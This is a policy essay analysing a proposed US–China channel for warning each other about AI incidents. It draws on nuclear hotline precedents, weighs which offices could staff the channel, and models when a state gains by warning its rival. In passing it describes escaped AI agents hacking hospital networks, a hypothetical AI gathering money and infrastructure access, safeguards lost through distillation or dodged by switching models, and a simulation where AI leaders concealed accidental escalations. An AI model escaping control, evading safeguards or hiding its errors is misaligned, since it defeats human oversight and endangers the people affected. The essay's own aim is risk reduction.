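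In July, Kimi K3 matched the most advanced OpenAI and Anthropic models on some measures, SiliconANGLE reported. A joint evaluation published that month by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies found that it performed significantly below other frontier models at hacking, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Bessent's estimate is therefore believable for some kinds of work but probably too generous for cyberattacks, one of the dangers he was warning about. Both results predate his remark by more than two months, which is a long time for these models.

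If the alleged rerouting took place, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's online service may unknowingly have been testing Claude part of the time. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

But a model can be dangerous without matching the best ones. The criminals in the cases Anthropic describes used its less capable models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos in any of these cybercrimes. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If an open-weight model can do such work as well as those models did, criminals have little need for more capable ones. This supports Bessent's concern better than the percentage does.

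"Without guardrails" is too strong if it means that Chinese developers build in none. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it, and that such a model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this copying, and its claim does not cover any safeguards Moonshot may have trained into Kimi afterwards.

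Safeguards also vary in strength across American models. Researchers at Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when its safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, they then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

Bessent's claim is better supported if he meant that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails with further training, but this is also true of American open-weight models.

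According to the summary of Bessent's speech of 10 November, five weeks after the Axios interview, each country would use the channel to warn about incidents involving its own models. That plan is hard to apply to the Kimi episode. Kimi is Chinese, so China would presumably have been responsible for the warning, but the data had gone to an American company, which was the first to report it, and the model that answered was American.

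## Who would send the warning, and who would answer

If the incident channel had existed when Anthropic accused Moonshot, officials would have had to decide which government owed the other a warning, and they would have needed someone to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, no public statement had yet identified who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

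A working channel needs an office at each end, someone with the authority to send a warning, an agreed form of message, a rule about replies, and enough practice that people know how to use it in an emergency. American and Soviet officials worked these out for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and a larger group of governments did so for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. The United States and China have had crisis lines since 1998, but Chinese officials have often not answered them.

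### The nuclear precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent his urgent messages by telegraph runner. He later recalled that the embassy could only pray the runner would not stop to chat with a girl. Ruhl (2024) tells this story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a direct line. They signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, according to the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation.

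The line was a teletype link, which sent typed text, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. It connected the two heads of government, so it was clear who had the authority to use it. Each side promised to deliver incoming messages to its leader promptly, but neither promised to answer. Operators tested the equipment every hour by sending each other messages, often passages from literature.

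The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is more exact about what a warning must contain. A notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely development and its "assumed or established cause". Because the cause can be "assumed", a government need not wait for its investigators to finish. Governments adopted the convention in September 1986, five months after the Soviet Union kept silent about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. The United States and China are both parties, so each already has a contact point for nuclear accidents that other governments can reach at any hour.

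In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. The centres run around the clock and exchange short, formatted notices that arms control treaties require, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026). The American centre is in the State Department. A diplomat directs it and a senior military officer, usually from the Air Force, is the deputy, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post by Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for questions about cyber incidents too, so there is a precedent for having an existing office handle a new subject.

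| | 1963 link | 1986 convention | 1987 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Terminals serving the two leaders | A contact point in each country, reachable at any hour | A round-the-clock centre in each capital |
| Authority to send | The head of government | The authority that each state has named | The government, under standing treaty rules |
| Message | Free text | A fixed list of facts | Standard forms |
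| Duty to reply | None, only prompt delivery to the leader | Prompt answers to further questions, where practicable | Depends on the treaty |
| Practice | Hourly test messages | International exercises | Regular treaty notices and yearly meetings |

The 1963 link and the 1987 centres differed most in who decided whether to send a message. A leader had to choose to use the link. For the centres, diplomats had decided years earlier which events called for a notice, so officials could send one without asking the president. An AI channel would benefit from the same arrangement as the centres, because many AI incidents will need a notice before a meeting can be held but won't be serious enough to involve a president.

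These precedents are better evidence of how to build a channel than of how much good it does. *Call me maybe*, a study for Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropists, found little empirical evidence about whether hotlines work. Governments keep most crisis messages secret, and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without the hotline. Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who were involved. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Washington and Moscow used their line dozens of times, and quotes US defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises".

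### The 1971 agreement, applied to AI

The closest model for an AI notice is the US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on nuclear accidents. In June 2024 Ruhl proposed that the United States and China sign an AI version, which could cover incidents as well as advance notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. The table lists the main provisions of the 1971 agreement.

| 1971 agreement | AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
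|---|---|---|
| Each side improves its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons | Each government sees that its developers guard against escapes, theft and misuse | Governments owned the weapons, but companies own most of the models |
| Each side gives immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war | Each side gives immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained AI incident that the other could take for an attack | An AI incident can look like an ordinary hack or software fault |
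| The owner of the weapon tries to make it harmless | The operator shuts the system down and cuts off its access | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Each side gives notice if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference | Each side gives notice if it finds an unidentified AI agent in sensitive networks | The notice shows the other side what its owner can detect |
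| Each side announces missile launches that will pass beyond its territory towards the other | Each side announces major training runs or new military systems | Companies and armed forces want to keep these secret |
| In other unexplained incidents, each side tries to avoid being misread and may ask for information | The same | Few, if both sides answer |
| Both sides use the 1963 link for urgent messages | Both sides use the incident channel | There is no sign that it has opened |

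The provisions on unexplained incidents and requests for information carry over best, and would have suited the November outages.

Advance notice is the part of missile agreements that applies least well to AI. The other side's satellites can see a missile launch, so announcing it gives little away and prevents a dangerous misunderstanding. The other government probably wouldn't notice a training run inside a data centre, and would have no reason to mistake it for an attack. Announcing one would mostly tell a competitor what was coming. The case for announcing new military AI systems is stronger, because they could encounter the other side's forces.

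The nuclear analogy also fails because companies, rather than governments, own the AI systems. Al-Sayed, a scientist writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, points out that a government sending a nuclear notice was reporting its own actions and understood them. The US government learned of some recent intrusions involving AI only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

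Al-Sayed's objection goes too far. The White House knew about the break-in at Hugging Face within days, despite weak rules, and could have passed on what it knew. Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries have poor domestic systems for reporting incidents, but think that waiting for mature ones would take too long. Their argument is stronger for incidents that companies disclose voluntarily or that victims notice. Al-Sayed's objection fully applies to incidents that a developer would like to hide, because the government would have nothing to send.

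An AI agreement would also need to set how serious an incident must be before a country reports it, or there could be too many notifications. OpenAI alone had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaving models by the end of September 2026. The 1971 agreement hardly needed such a threshold beyond the risk of war, because possible nuclear detonations are so rare.

The 1971 agreement was also mainly about the two countries' own weapons. Ruhl imagines China learning that an advanced AI system in a third country has begun to accumulate money on stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure. Neither government would own that system, so neither would have to report it under the November plan, in which each warns about "its models". An explicit right to raise any urgent AI incident would solve this with almost no downside.

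### The calls that Beijing did not take

The first direct line between the American and Chinese leaders dates from April 1998, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan announced a secure telephone link. In February 2008 the two armed forces agreed on a defence telephone link, and they added video in 2015. President Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in September 2015. Freeman and McFarland date that hotline to 2016, probably because it took until then to set up. If so, it normally takes some months to turn a summit promise into a working line, and the lack of news about the AI channel in early December is less surprising.

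These lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001, after a US Navy surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in mid-air, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. In 2022, neither the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, nor the country's top general, Mark Milley, could reach his Chinese counterpart during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon, China's defense minister refused Austin's call on the defense link because, his ministry said, the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

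Accounts of 2001 differ slightly. Elmgren and Koh describe an unanswered call on the leaders' hotline, whereas Freeman and McFarland describe the ambassador's call to the ministry. The second account is more specific. If it is right, a better hotline would not have helped, because the ambassador was in Beijing and could already phone the ministry.

The defence link has worked at least once. In the autumn of 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. Milley used the link to reassure his counterpart. According to Ruhl, Milley reportedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack. Freeman and McFarland think the call worked because China thought American military action might be imminent and wanted to know what the United States intended. They also give some credit to unofficial contacts between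 retired officers and scholars, who had passed on China's worries.

Equipment explains little of this record, although Elmgren and Koh report that setting up a call on the defence link takes 48 hours' notice. The more serious obstacle is authority. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system built to send instructions down, in which junior officials can decide little and risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government. No one wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Some Chinese leaders also doubt that crisis lines serve their interests at all.

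In each of the failed calls, an American official wanted to discuss a confrontation between the two countries, so the record may make an AI channel look less promising than it is. A warning about an escaped AI agent is useful as soon as someone in Beijing reads it, even if nobody there is allowed to discuss it. An incident caused by criminals or a technical fault may also be less contentious. But the sender would still want to know whether the other side believed the warning, and couldn't tell if nobody replied.

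### What the September summit added

At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported, but they set no date for the planned memorandum between their armed forces. The promise resembles one from November 2025, when US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced new military channels after meeting his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland called that announcement a ritual unlikely to have any practical effect.

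The memorandum and the AI channel are separate items in the Chinese list, and it is not clear which would cover an accident with a military AI system. If a software failure caused a drone to drift towards a Chinese ship, that would be both an AI incident and a military one. In September Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a dedicated military hotline for such cases, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). One side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

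Neither government has endorsed Jiang's proposal. A second AI line would send warnings of military accidents to people who understand military systems, but it would force officials to choose between two lines before they knew what had happened. It would be simpler for the receiving government to accept a warning on either line and pass it to the right office.

### Which office should run it

The US Treasury and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng negotiated the proposal, so they are the obvious candidates to run the channel. They have a working relationship and direct access to their presidents. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want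 to be involved. He Lifeng is mainly responsible for finance, commerce and trade with the United States. He does not run the internet regulator, the police or the intelligence services, any of which might be the first to learn of an incident. A trade office is also poorly suited to running a duty desk around the clock.

The security councils are closer to the leaders. In China, the most important figure might be Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who holds positions on both the Communist Party's national security commission and the commission that oversees the CAC, the internet regulator. Asia Society expects warnings sent through the CAC to reach the top quickly because of his dual role. In the United States, Freeman and McFarland suggest attaching a non-political coordinator to the National Security Council, who would stay when the president changed. That would address the problem of turnover,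 since the people who staffed the Geneva talks had left by the time anyone might have arranged a second round.

Foreign ministries have the most experience of sending notices, and the State Department already runs the American nuclear centre. China's foreign ministry has formally made its arms control department responsible for AI, as Baptista and Chen report, whereas Washington spreads the subject across several agencies. But the Chinese ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI, according to Asia Society. A Chinese diplomat could receive a warning quickly and then have trouble getting anyone to act on it.

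CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could judge whether a warning was alarming, but it has no authority to speak for the United States. It has no exact Chinese equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some members test models, but the association itself does not. Asia Society thinks the dialogue might push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller, more powerful group.

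The main proposals all address this split by combining offices. Asia Society expects technical bodies to communicate under the supervision of diplomatic and national security institutions, and thinks this arrangement will take at least one to two years to emerge. Its reason is that a leader's endorsement "produces a channel, not a process" if there are no agencies to carry it out.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts from the main agencies. They say the Geneva talks were disappointing because the United States sent experts while China sent political officials, though Asia Society blames a lack of technical expertise on both sides. They had heard a rumour that China might send Cai Qi to the new dialogue, and advised the United States to send someone of similar political standing along with its experts.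 Their advice covers who should attend meetings, but a channel also needs people on duty between them.

Elmgren and Koh come closest to describing that office. The State Department would lead, with CAISI's support, perhaps through an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. China's foreign ministry would work with the CAC, or the CAC would lead so that warnings reached technical staff at once. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first, as in 2022, when China cancelled several military dialogues to protest Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

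Pairing State with CAISI looks the most practical of these options, because State already has a centre open day and night and CAISI is the office that knows the AI companies best. But CAISI is politically weak and the State Department did not negotiate this agreement, so neither could easily insist that Bessent or the president read a warning from Beijing. The Treasury and He Lifeng could therefore remain the political sponsors, with a standing instruction that the duty office may call them directly.

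Choosing the Chinese agency is harder. The CAC receives the fastest domestic reports and has a short route to Xi. But it also handles censorship and data security, so an American official might hesitate to send it details of a flaw in an American system. American officials would be more comfortable dealing with the foreign ministry, but it would be slower.

Some people have objected to treating AI as an arms control subject, which would affect the choice of office to handle warnings. When asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of data. That is a good argument against negotiating limits on models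 now, but a weaker one against using an arms control office to pass on messages, since neither side would have to accept any limits.

### What the message should contain, and how to practise

Elmgren and Koh want messages to contain only technical facts. They would exclude intelligence exchanges, arguments about AI policy and accusations about who was responsible. A shared template would save time and prevent some misunderstandings, especially in translation. It could draw on existing work such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases.

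Suppose the escaped maintenance agent from the earlier example had also entered a hospital network in Shanghai. Using the 1986 list of facts and Jiang's three descriptions, the US government might notify China that an AI agent run by a private company had left the company's control on a given date and entered hospital systems in both countries. It would state that it had not ordered this, that the cause was still under investigation and that the agent might still be active. It would list signs by which Chinese hospitals could recognise the agent, name a technical contact, and promise an update within six hours. It could leave out the model's design and the exact method of entry, because the hospitals could disconnect their systems without knowing either.

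At the October event that China Daily reported, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, proposed an even smaller first step. Under "selective sharing", the two sides would exchange limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. This would be easier to agree on than a full list of reportable events, but a government that chooses what to share can leave out the incident the other most needs to hear about.

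A reply could be very short. Freeman and McFarland endorse Ruhl's idea of a text-based line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally answering it. This suits the Chinese system as they describe it, because a junior officer could confirm receipt while the leadership decided what to say. The two countries could then also promise, as in the 1986 convention, to answer follow-up questions promptly where practicable. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, but a rule that each side confirm receipt within an hour would be little burden and would at least show the sender that the line worked.

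Practice may be the easiest part to arrange, but also to neglect. Elmgren and Koh recommend regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel in use. In another IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks lasted for many years, but they were among the meetings China cancelled in August 2022.

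A channel that depended entirely on meetings would have the same weakness. Routine messages between duty officers are less visible, so cancelling them would be a less effective protest. The officers could share public information, as Chan suggests. Once a month, each side could fill in the template for an incident that newspapers had already covered, and the other could acknowledge it and ask one question. Both sides would learn whether they understood words such as "serious" in the same way, without revealing secrets.

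## Why a state would warn its rival or stay silent

Neither government has promised to use the channel, so each will presumably send a warning only when its officials think doing so serves their own country. Self-interest sometimes leads rivals to help each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that both sides clearly gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing much about American weapons. A warning about an AI incident can reveal much more than those designs did.

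### An accident that looks like an attack

The main argument for warnings is still the Fudan University researchers' point about mistaken retaliation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, repeated it about two weeks before Bessent announced his proposal. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao wrote that a false alarm or an unintended cyber operation could easily look deliberate to the other side, which might have little time or information to find out otherwise.

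Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* points out that retaliating with AI-enabled weapons also creates another chance for such a weapon to fail. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that real attackers could add to the confusion by using AI-made disinformation to hide who was responsible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends safeguards that leave people time to verify and deliberate before they do anything irreversible. An early warning could provide some of that time.

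In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a researcher at King's College London, tested how AI models handle accidents in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and separately chose what they would actually do. On 46 turns, across 18 of the games, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and notified only that player. The program prompted the affected models to consider telling their opponents, but none ever told an opponent that the escalation was unintended. The opponents took the accidents for aggression. In two games, the program replaced a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2 with all-out nuclear war.

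This is weak evidence about governments. The models are now old, they were competing for territory, and they used the same statements to announce their intentions and to bluff. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, so its opponents would have had good reason to doubt an apology. People have sometimes done better, as Milley did when he phoned his Chinese counterpart in 2020. Payne suggests that the models may have judged ambiguity to be in their interest, or may have been poor at this kind of communication. A standing rule would help with both problems, because officials would not have to decide during a crisis whether to admit a mistake.

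### Dangers to both countries

Some incidents would harm both countries even if neither suspected the other of an attack. S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, point out that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have effects around the world. American companies would run short of parts. Those that used the same software as the Chinese factories might be attacked next, and a warning could give them time to protect themselves.

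An AI agent that has escaped its operators' control may attack whatever it can reach, in either country. Before the Beijing summit in May, three American researchers went to China to discuss this danger with their Chinese counterparts (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026).

Terrorists and criminals also threaten both countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommended narrow talks on extreme risks so that both governments could guard against misuse that neither can contain alone. Such cooperation has some precedent. Bucknall and colleagues cite US-China agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency.

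A government has less reason to warn its rival when only the rival is in danger. Suppose Chinese police learned that a gang was preparing to attack American hospitals. China would gain little directly by telling the United States, and might have to explain how it knew. It would warn mainly in the hope that the Americans would do the same for China one day. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity the first of three principles for cooperation on AI and says the two countries should exchange reports of safety incidents, among other things, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

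### When sending a warning pays

A government can compare the harm that a warning might prevent with what it would give away by sending one. Considering only the danger of misreading, sending pays when:

cut in the chance of misreading × loss from misreading > cost of disclosure

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an American AI agent has damaged a Chinese network by accident. If the United States stays silent, there is a 10% chance that China will take the accident for an attack and retaliate, which would do the United States 1,000 units of harm. A warning would cut that chance to 5%, reducing the expected harm from 100 units to 50. The United States should therefore send the warning if the secrets it reveals would do less than 50 units of harm, and stay silent if they would do more.

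The result depends heavily on the circumstances. During a crisis over Taiwan, the chance of misreading might be 40%, and a warning that halved it would be worth 200. The United States should then send the warning even if it lost 80 by doing so. But officials are likely to be most protective of their secrets in such a crisis. They also have no reliable way to estimate any of these numbers, so the formula is more useful for identifying what to consider than for making the decision.

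The formula also leaves out the other country's losses. If China would also lose 1,000 units from retaliation, the American warning saves China 50. The warning then saves the two countries 100 in total, but the United States loses 80 by sending it and saves only 50. Now suppose that each country has one such accident and both have agreed to send warnings. Each loses 80 by sending its own warning and saves 50 from each of the two warnings, so it comes out 20 ahead. An agreement can thus make warnings worthwhile that neither government would send on its own. But each would do better by receiving warnings and sending none, and it could probably get away with this for a while, because the other side often can't tell that it has kept silent.

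### What a warning reveals

The most obvious reason for silence is that a warning may reveal what a country's AI can do and where its defences are weak. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks that rivals run when they cooperate on AI safety:

- the work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
- it may help the rival catch up;
- it may expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid;
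- it may give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden way into a shared system.

They think common protocols, including standards for reporting AI incidents, carry relatively little risk, because the two sides can write down what both already know. A warning about a real incident is riskier because it tells the other side something new. If the United States described exactly how an agent had got into a hospital network, China could use the same method.

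A government can reduce this risk by leaving out technical details, as in the earlier example of an agent loose in hospitals in both countries. In the formula, this might lower the warning's downside from 80 to 30 while keeping most of its value. This works less well for cases like the cryptographic weaknesses, because the danger lies in the method itself. The United States could still tell China which systems to replace, though even that would be a strong hint about where to look for the weaknesses.

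A warning may also reveal how the government sending it learned of the incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses ten real cases to test rules for reporting AI incidents to other countries. In one case, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence had planted propaganda for AI models to learn from. The evidence came from intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors. A government warning another about such a network could cite the journalists and auditors and leave out its intelligence sources.

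The hardest case is a warning that reveals a breakthrough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state might risk even nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's best AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. If an American model escaped from a laboratory after making itself much more capable, a full warning would reveal that improvement, which might frighten China more than the escape.

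Other researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials so that neither side mistakes rapid AI progress for a sign of imminent aggression. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, proposing that the two countries share the locations of major data centres and updates on what their unreleased systems can do. This would help each country judge how close the other was to a catastrophically dangerous system, and could help them later reach agreements that both could verify.

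Regular updates would make any single piece of news less shocking, but the two governments don't exchange them yet, so the first warning about a breakthrough would arrive without context. Silence would also be risky, because China might learn of the escape from the agent's victims or from its own spies. It would then have the same frightening news and a reason to think the Americans had hidden it. Most incidents don't raise this problem. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, showed that AI agents could hack well, but nobody treated it as grounds for war.

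### Blame

A government that admits an accident gives its rival a grievance, and perhaps evidence for sanctions. Each government already treats flaws in the other's technology as a reason for restrictions. Xiao notes that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in it. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a fault in a Chinese model could reasonably expect the United States to cite that fault later to justify sanctions.

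The two governments could agree to keep warnings confidential and not to treat them as admissions of fault. Xiao wants similar protection for scientists, so they can discuss difficult questions without putting themselves or their institutions at risk. But confidentiality would be hard to enforce. If a president chose to publicise a warning, the country that sent it could do little except stop sending more. That threat might keep routine warnings confidential, but probably not a warning about something that had killed people.

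A state that stays silent also risks blame, as the Soviet Union found after Chernobyl. A government that reports its own accident has a chance to explain it first. Once an accident is public, a government loses almost nothing by reporting it to its rival. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July, both companies paused training on new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. Because the break-ins were already public, Washington could have privately assured Beijing, without further embarrassment, that no government had ordered the hacking.

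Cai says that China would not accept being "folded passively into" risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. If Washington wrote the list of reportable incidents, every Chinese warning would look like compliance with American rules, giving officials in Beijing another reason not to send one.

### How far to believe a warning

A warning may also be false. A government could attack its rival and then claim that an AI agent had escaped. Officials who receive a warning will think of this at once, and their doubts make honest warnings less useful.

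Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States detects an AI agent from China in its networks and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It knows from experience that China sends a warning after 80% of accidents, and also after 40% of attacks, which China falsely calls accidents. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, the United States would receive 80 honest warnings and 40 false ones. After a warning, the chance that the incident was an accident would therefore rise from 50% to 67% (80 out of 120). If checks reduced false warnings to 10% of attacks, 80 out of 90 warnings would be honest, and the chance would rise to 89%.

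| | False warnings after 40% of attacks | False warnings after 10% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings after 100 accidents | 80 | 80 |
| Warnings after 100 attacks | 40 | 10 |
| Chance of an accident if a warning comes | 67% | 89% |
| Chance of an accident if no warning comes | 25% | 18% |

The last row of the table shows that silence becomes suspicious once warnings are common. If China says nothing, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to 25%, or to 18% with the checks. This gives an honest government another reason to send a warning. But the suspicion is unfair to a government that hasn't yet heard about the incident from its own companies. A short message saying that officials had seen reports and were looking into them would help.

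Warnings are less convincing in a crisis. If the United States initially put the chance of an accident at only 20%, a warning without the checks would raise that estimate to 33%, and the Americans would still think an attack twice as likely as an accident. With the checks, the estimate would rise to 67%. In a crisis, a warning might therefore reduce the chance of misreading by much less than the half assumed in the first example.

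The checks would have to test facts, because governments rarely believe each other about motives. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to hack for trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A warning that an attack was an accident is also a claim about intent, but the United States could check whether the agent stopped when China said it had been shut down, and whether it had behaved as China described. Godek and Elmgren include consultation and review after each incident among the functions of their proposed dialogue. Such reviews would come too late to prevent a misreading, but a government that expected awkward questions later might be less willing to lie.

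The timing of a warning is also evidence of whether the incident was an accident. An attacker who hopes to remain unknown will not volunteer that the agent was its own, so a government that reports an accident before the victim has traced it is more believable than one that calls it an accident after being caught. False warnings are probably rarest in the first hours and most common after an accusation, so both governments have good reason to want warnings quickly, even if the facts are incomplete.

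A third party might also forge a warning. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI-made disinformation will make crises harder to manage, though better tools for communication and early warning could offset this. A dedicated line between two known offices protects fairly well against forgery, because an official who receives a strange message by another route can use the line to check whether it is real.

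### Verdicts on the channel

Most of the Chinese scholars who have written about the talks want narrow cooperation. Xiao considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. She proposes starting with contact points for AI emergencies in the relevant agencies, which could later develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. She also criticizes her own government, which in early September had not publicly said what it wanted from the dialogue and had left the United States to shape much of the agenda. Cai would limit cooperation to serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

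These scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, but their views are evidence of what people close to policy in Beijing can support in public. A channel for incidents fits those views well.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, thinks the two countries don't need to trust each other first. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he says the American proposal only requires both to acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, in the same article, expected substance to come "only after mutual trust is built", though he was speaking of the AI talks in general. Sun seems to be right about sending a warning, which a government can do for selfish reasons. Chen's view applies better to receiving one. As the second example shows, a warning from a distrusted sender may not persuade many people,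 and Chinese leaders have often declined American calls at tense moments.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easily achievable as a confidence-building measure. But he doubted that the two countries would use it effectively and said it would do little to reduce their competition. His most serious criticism, which is close to Al-Sayed's, was that it lacked a role for private companies.

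*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which limits what each side may have. It suggests that the time for arms control on AI may not have come, and recommends confidence-building in the meantime. The notification channel is a confidence-building measure, so its failure to slow the race is not much of an objection to it. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the summit, was guarded about a slowdown, but its headline continued, "Don't count them out either."

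American conservatives have been more sceptical. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) advised officials to doubt that guardrails would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior" if nobody could enforce or verify them. He wanted Americans to judge the summit by what China carried out rather than by "symbolic deliverables". Harding wrote before Bessent announced the proposal, so he was not assessing the channel itself, but it too lacks enforcement and verification.

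His caution applies more strongly to a promise of restraint than to a warning line. The United States might be worse off for keeping a promise not to build something if China secretly broke the same promise. If China never used the channel, the United States would have lost little, provided that it did not relax its own defences or keep sending valuable warnings without receiving any. Harding's test of implementation is still a good one, and the channel had not passed it by early December.

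Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says both governments might want to talk without acting, whether to add an item to a thin summit document, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules. Critics made a similar argument about China's slow enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking. Kimmel accepts these points but does not think they rule out cooperation on dangers to both countries.

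Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six participants in unofficial dialogues on AI safety, to rate the chance of meaningful progress on twelve topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with importance, the leading topics also included help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from non-state actors. The sample was small, with thirteen people drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts, but the greater pessimism of those who had negotiated with China is still informative.

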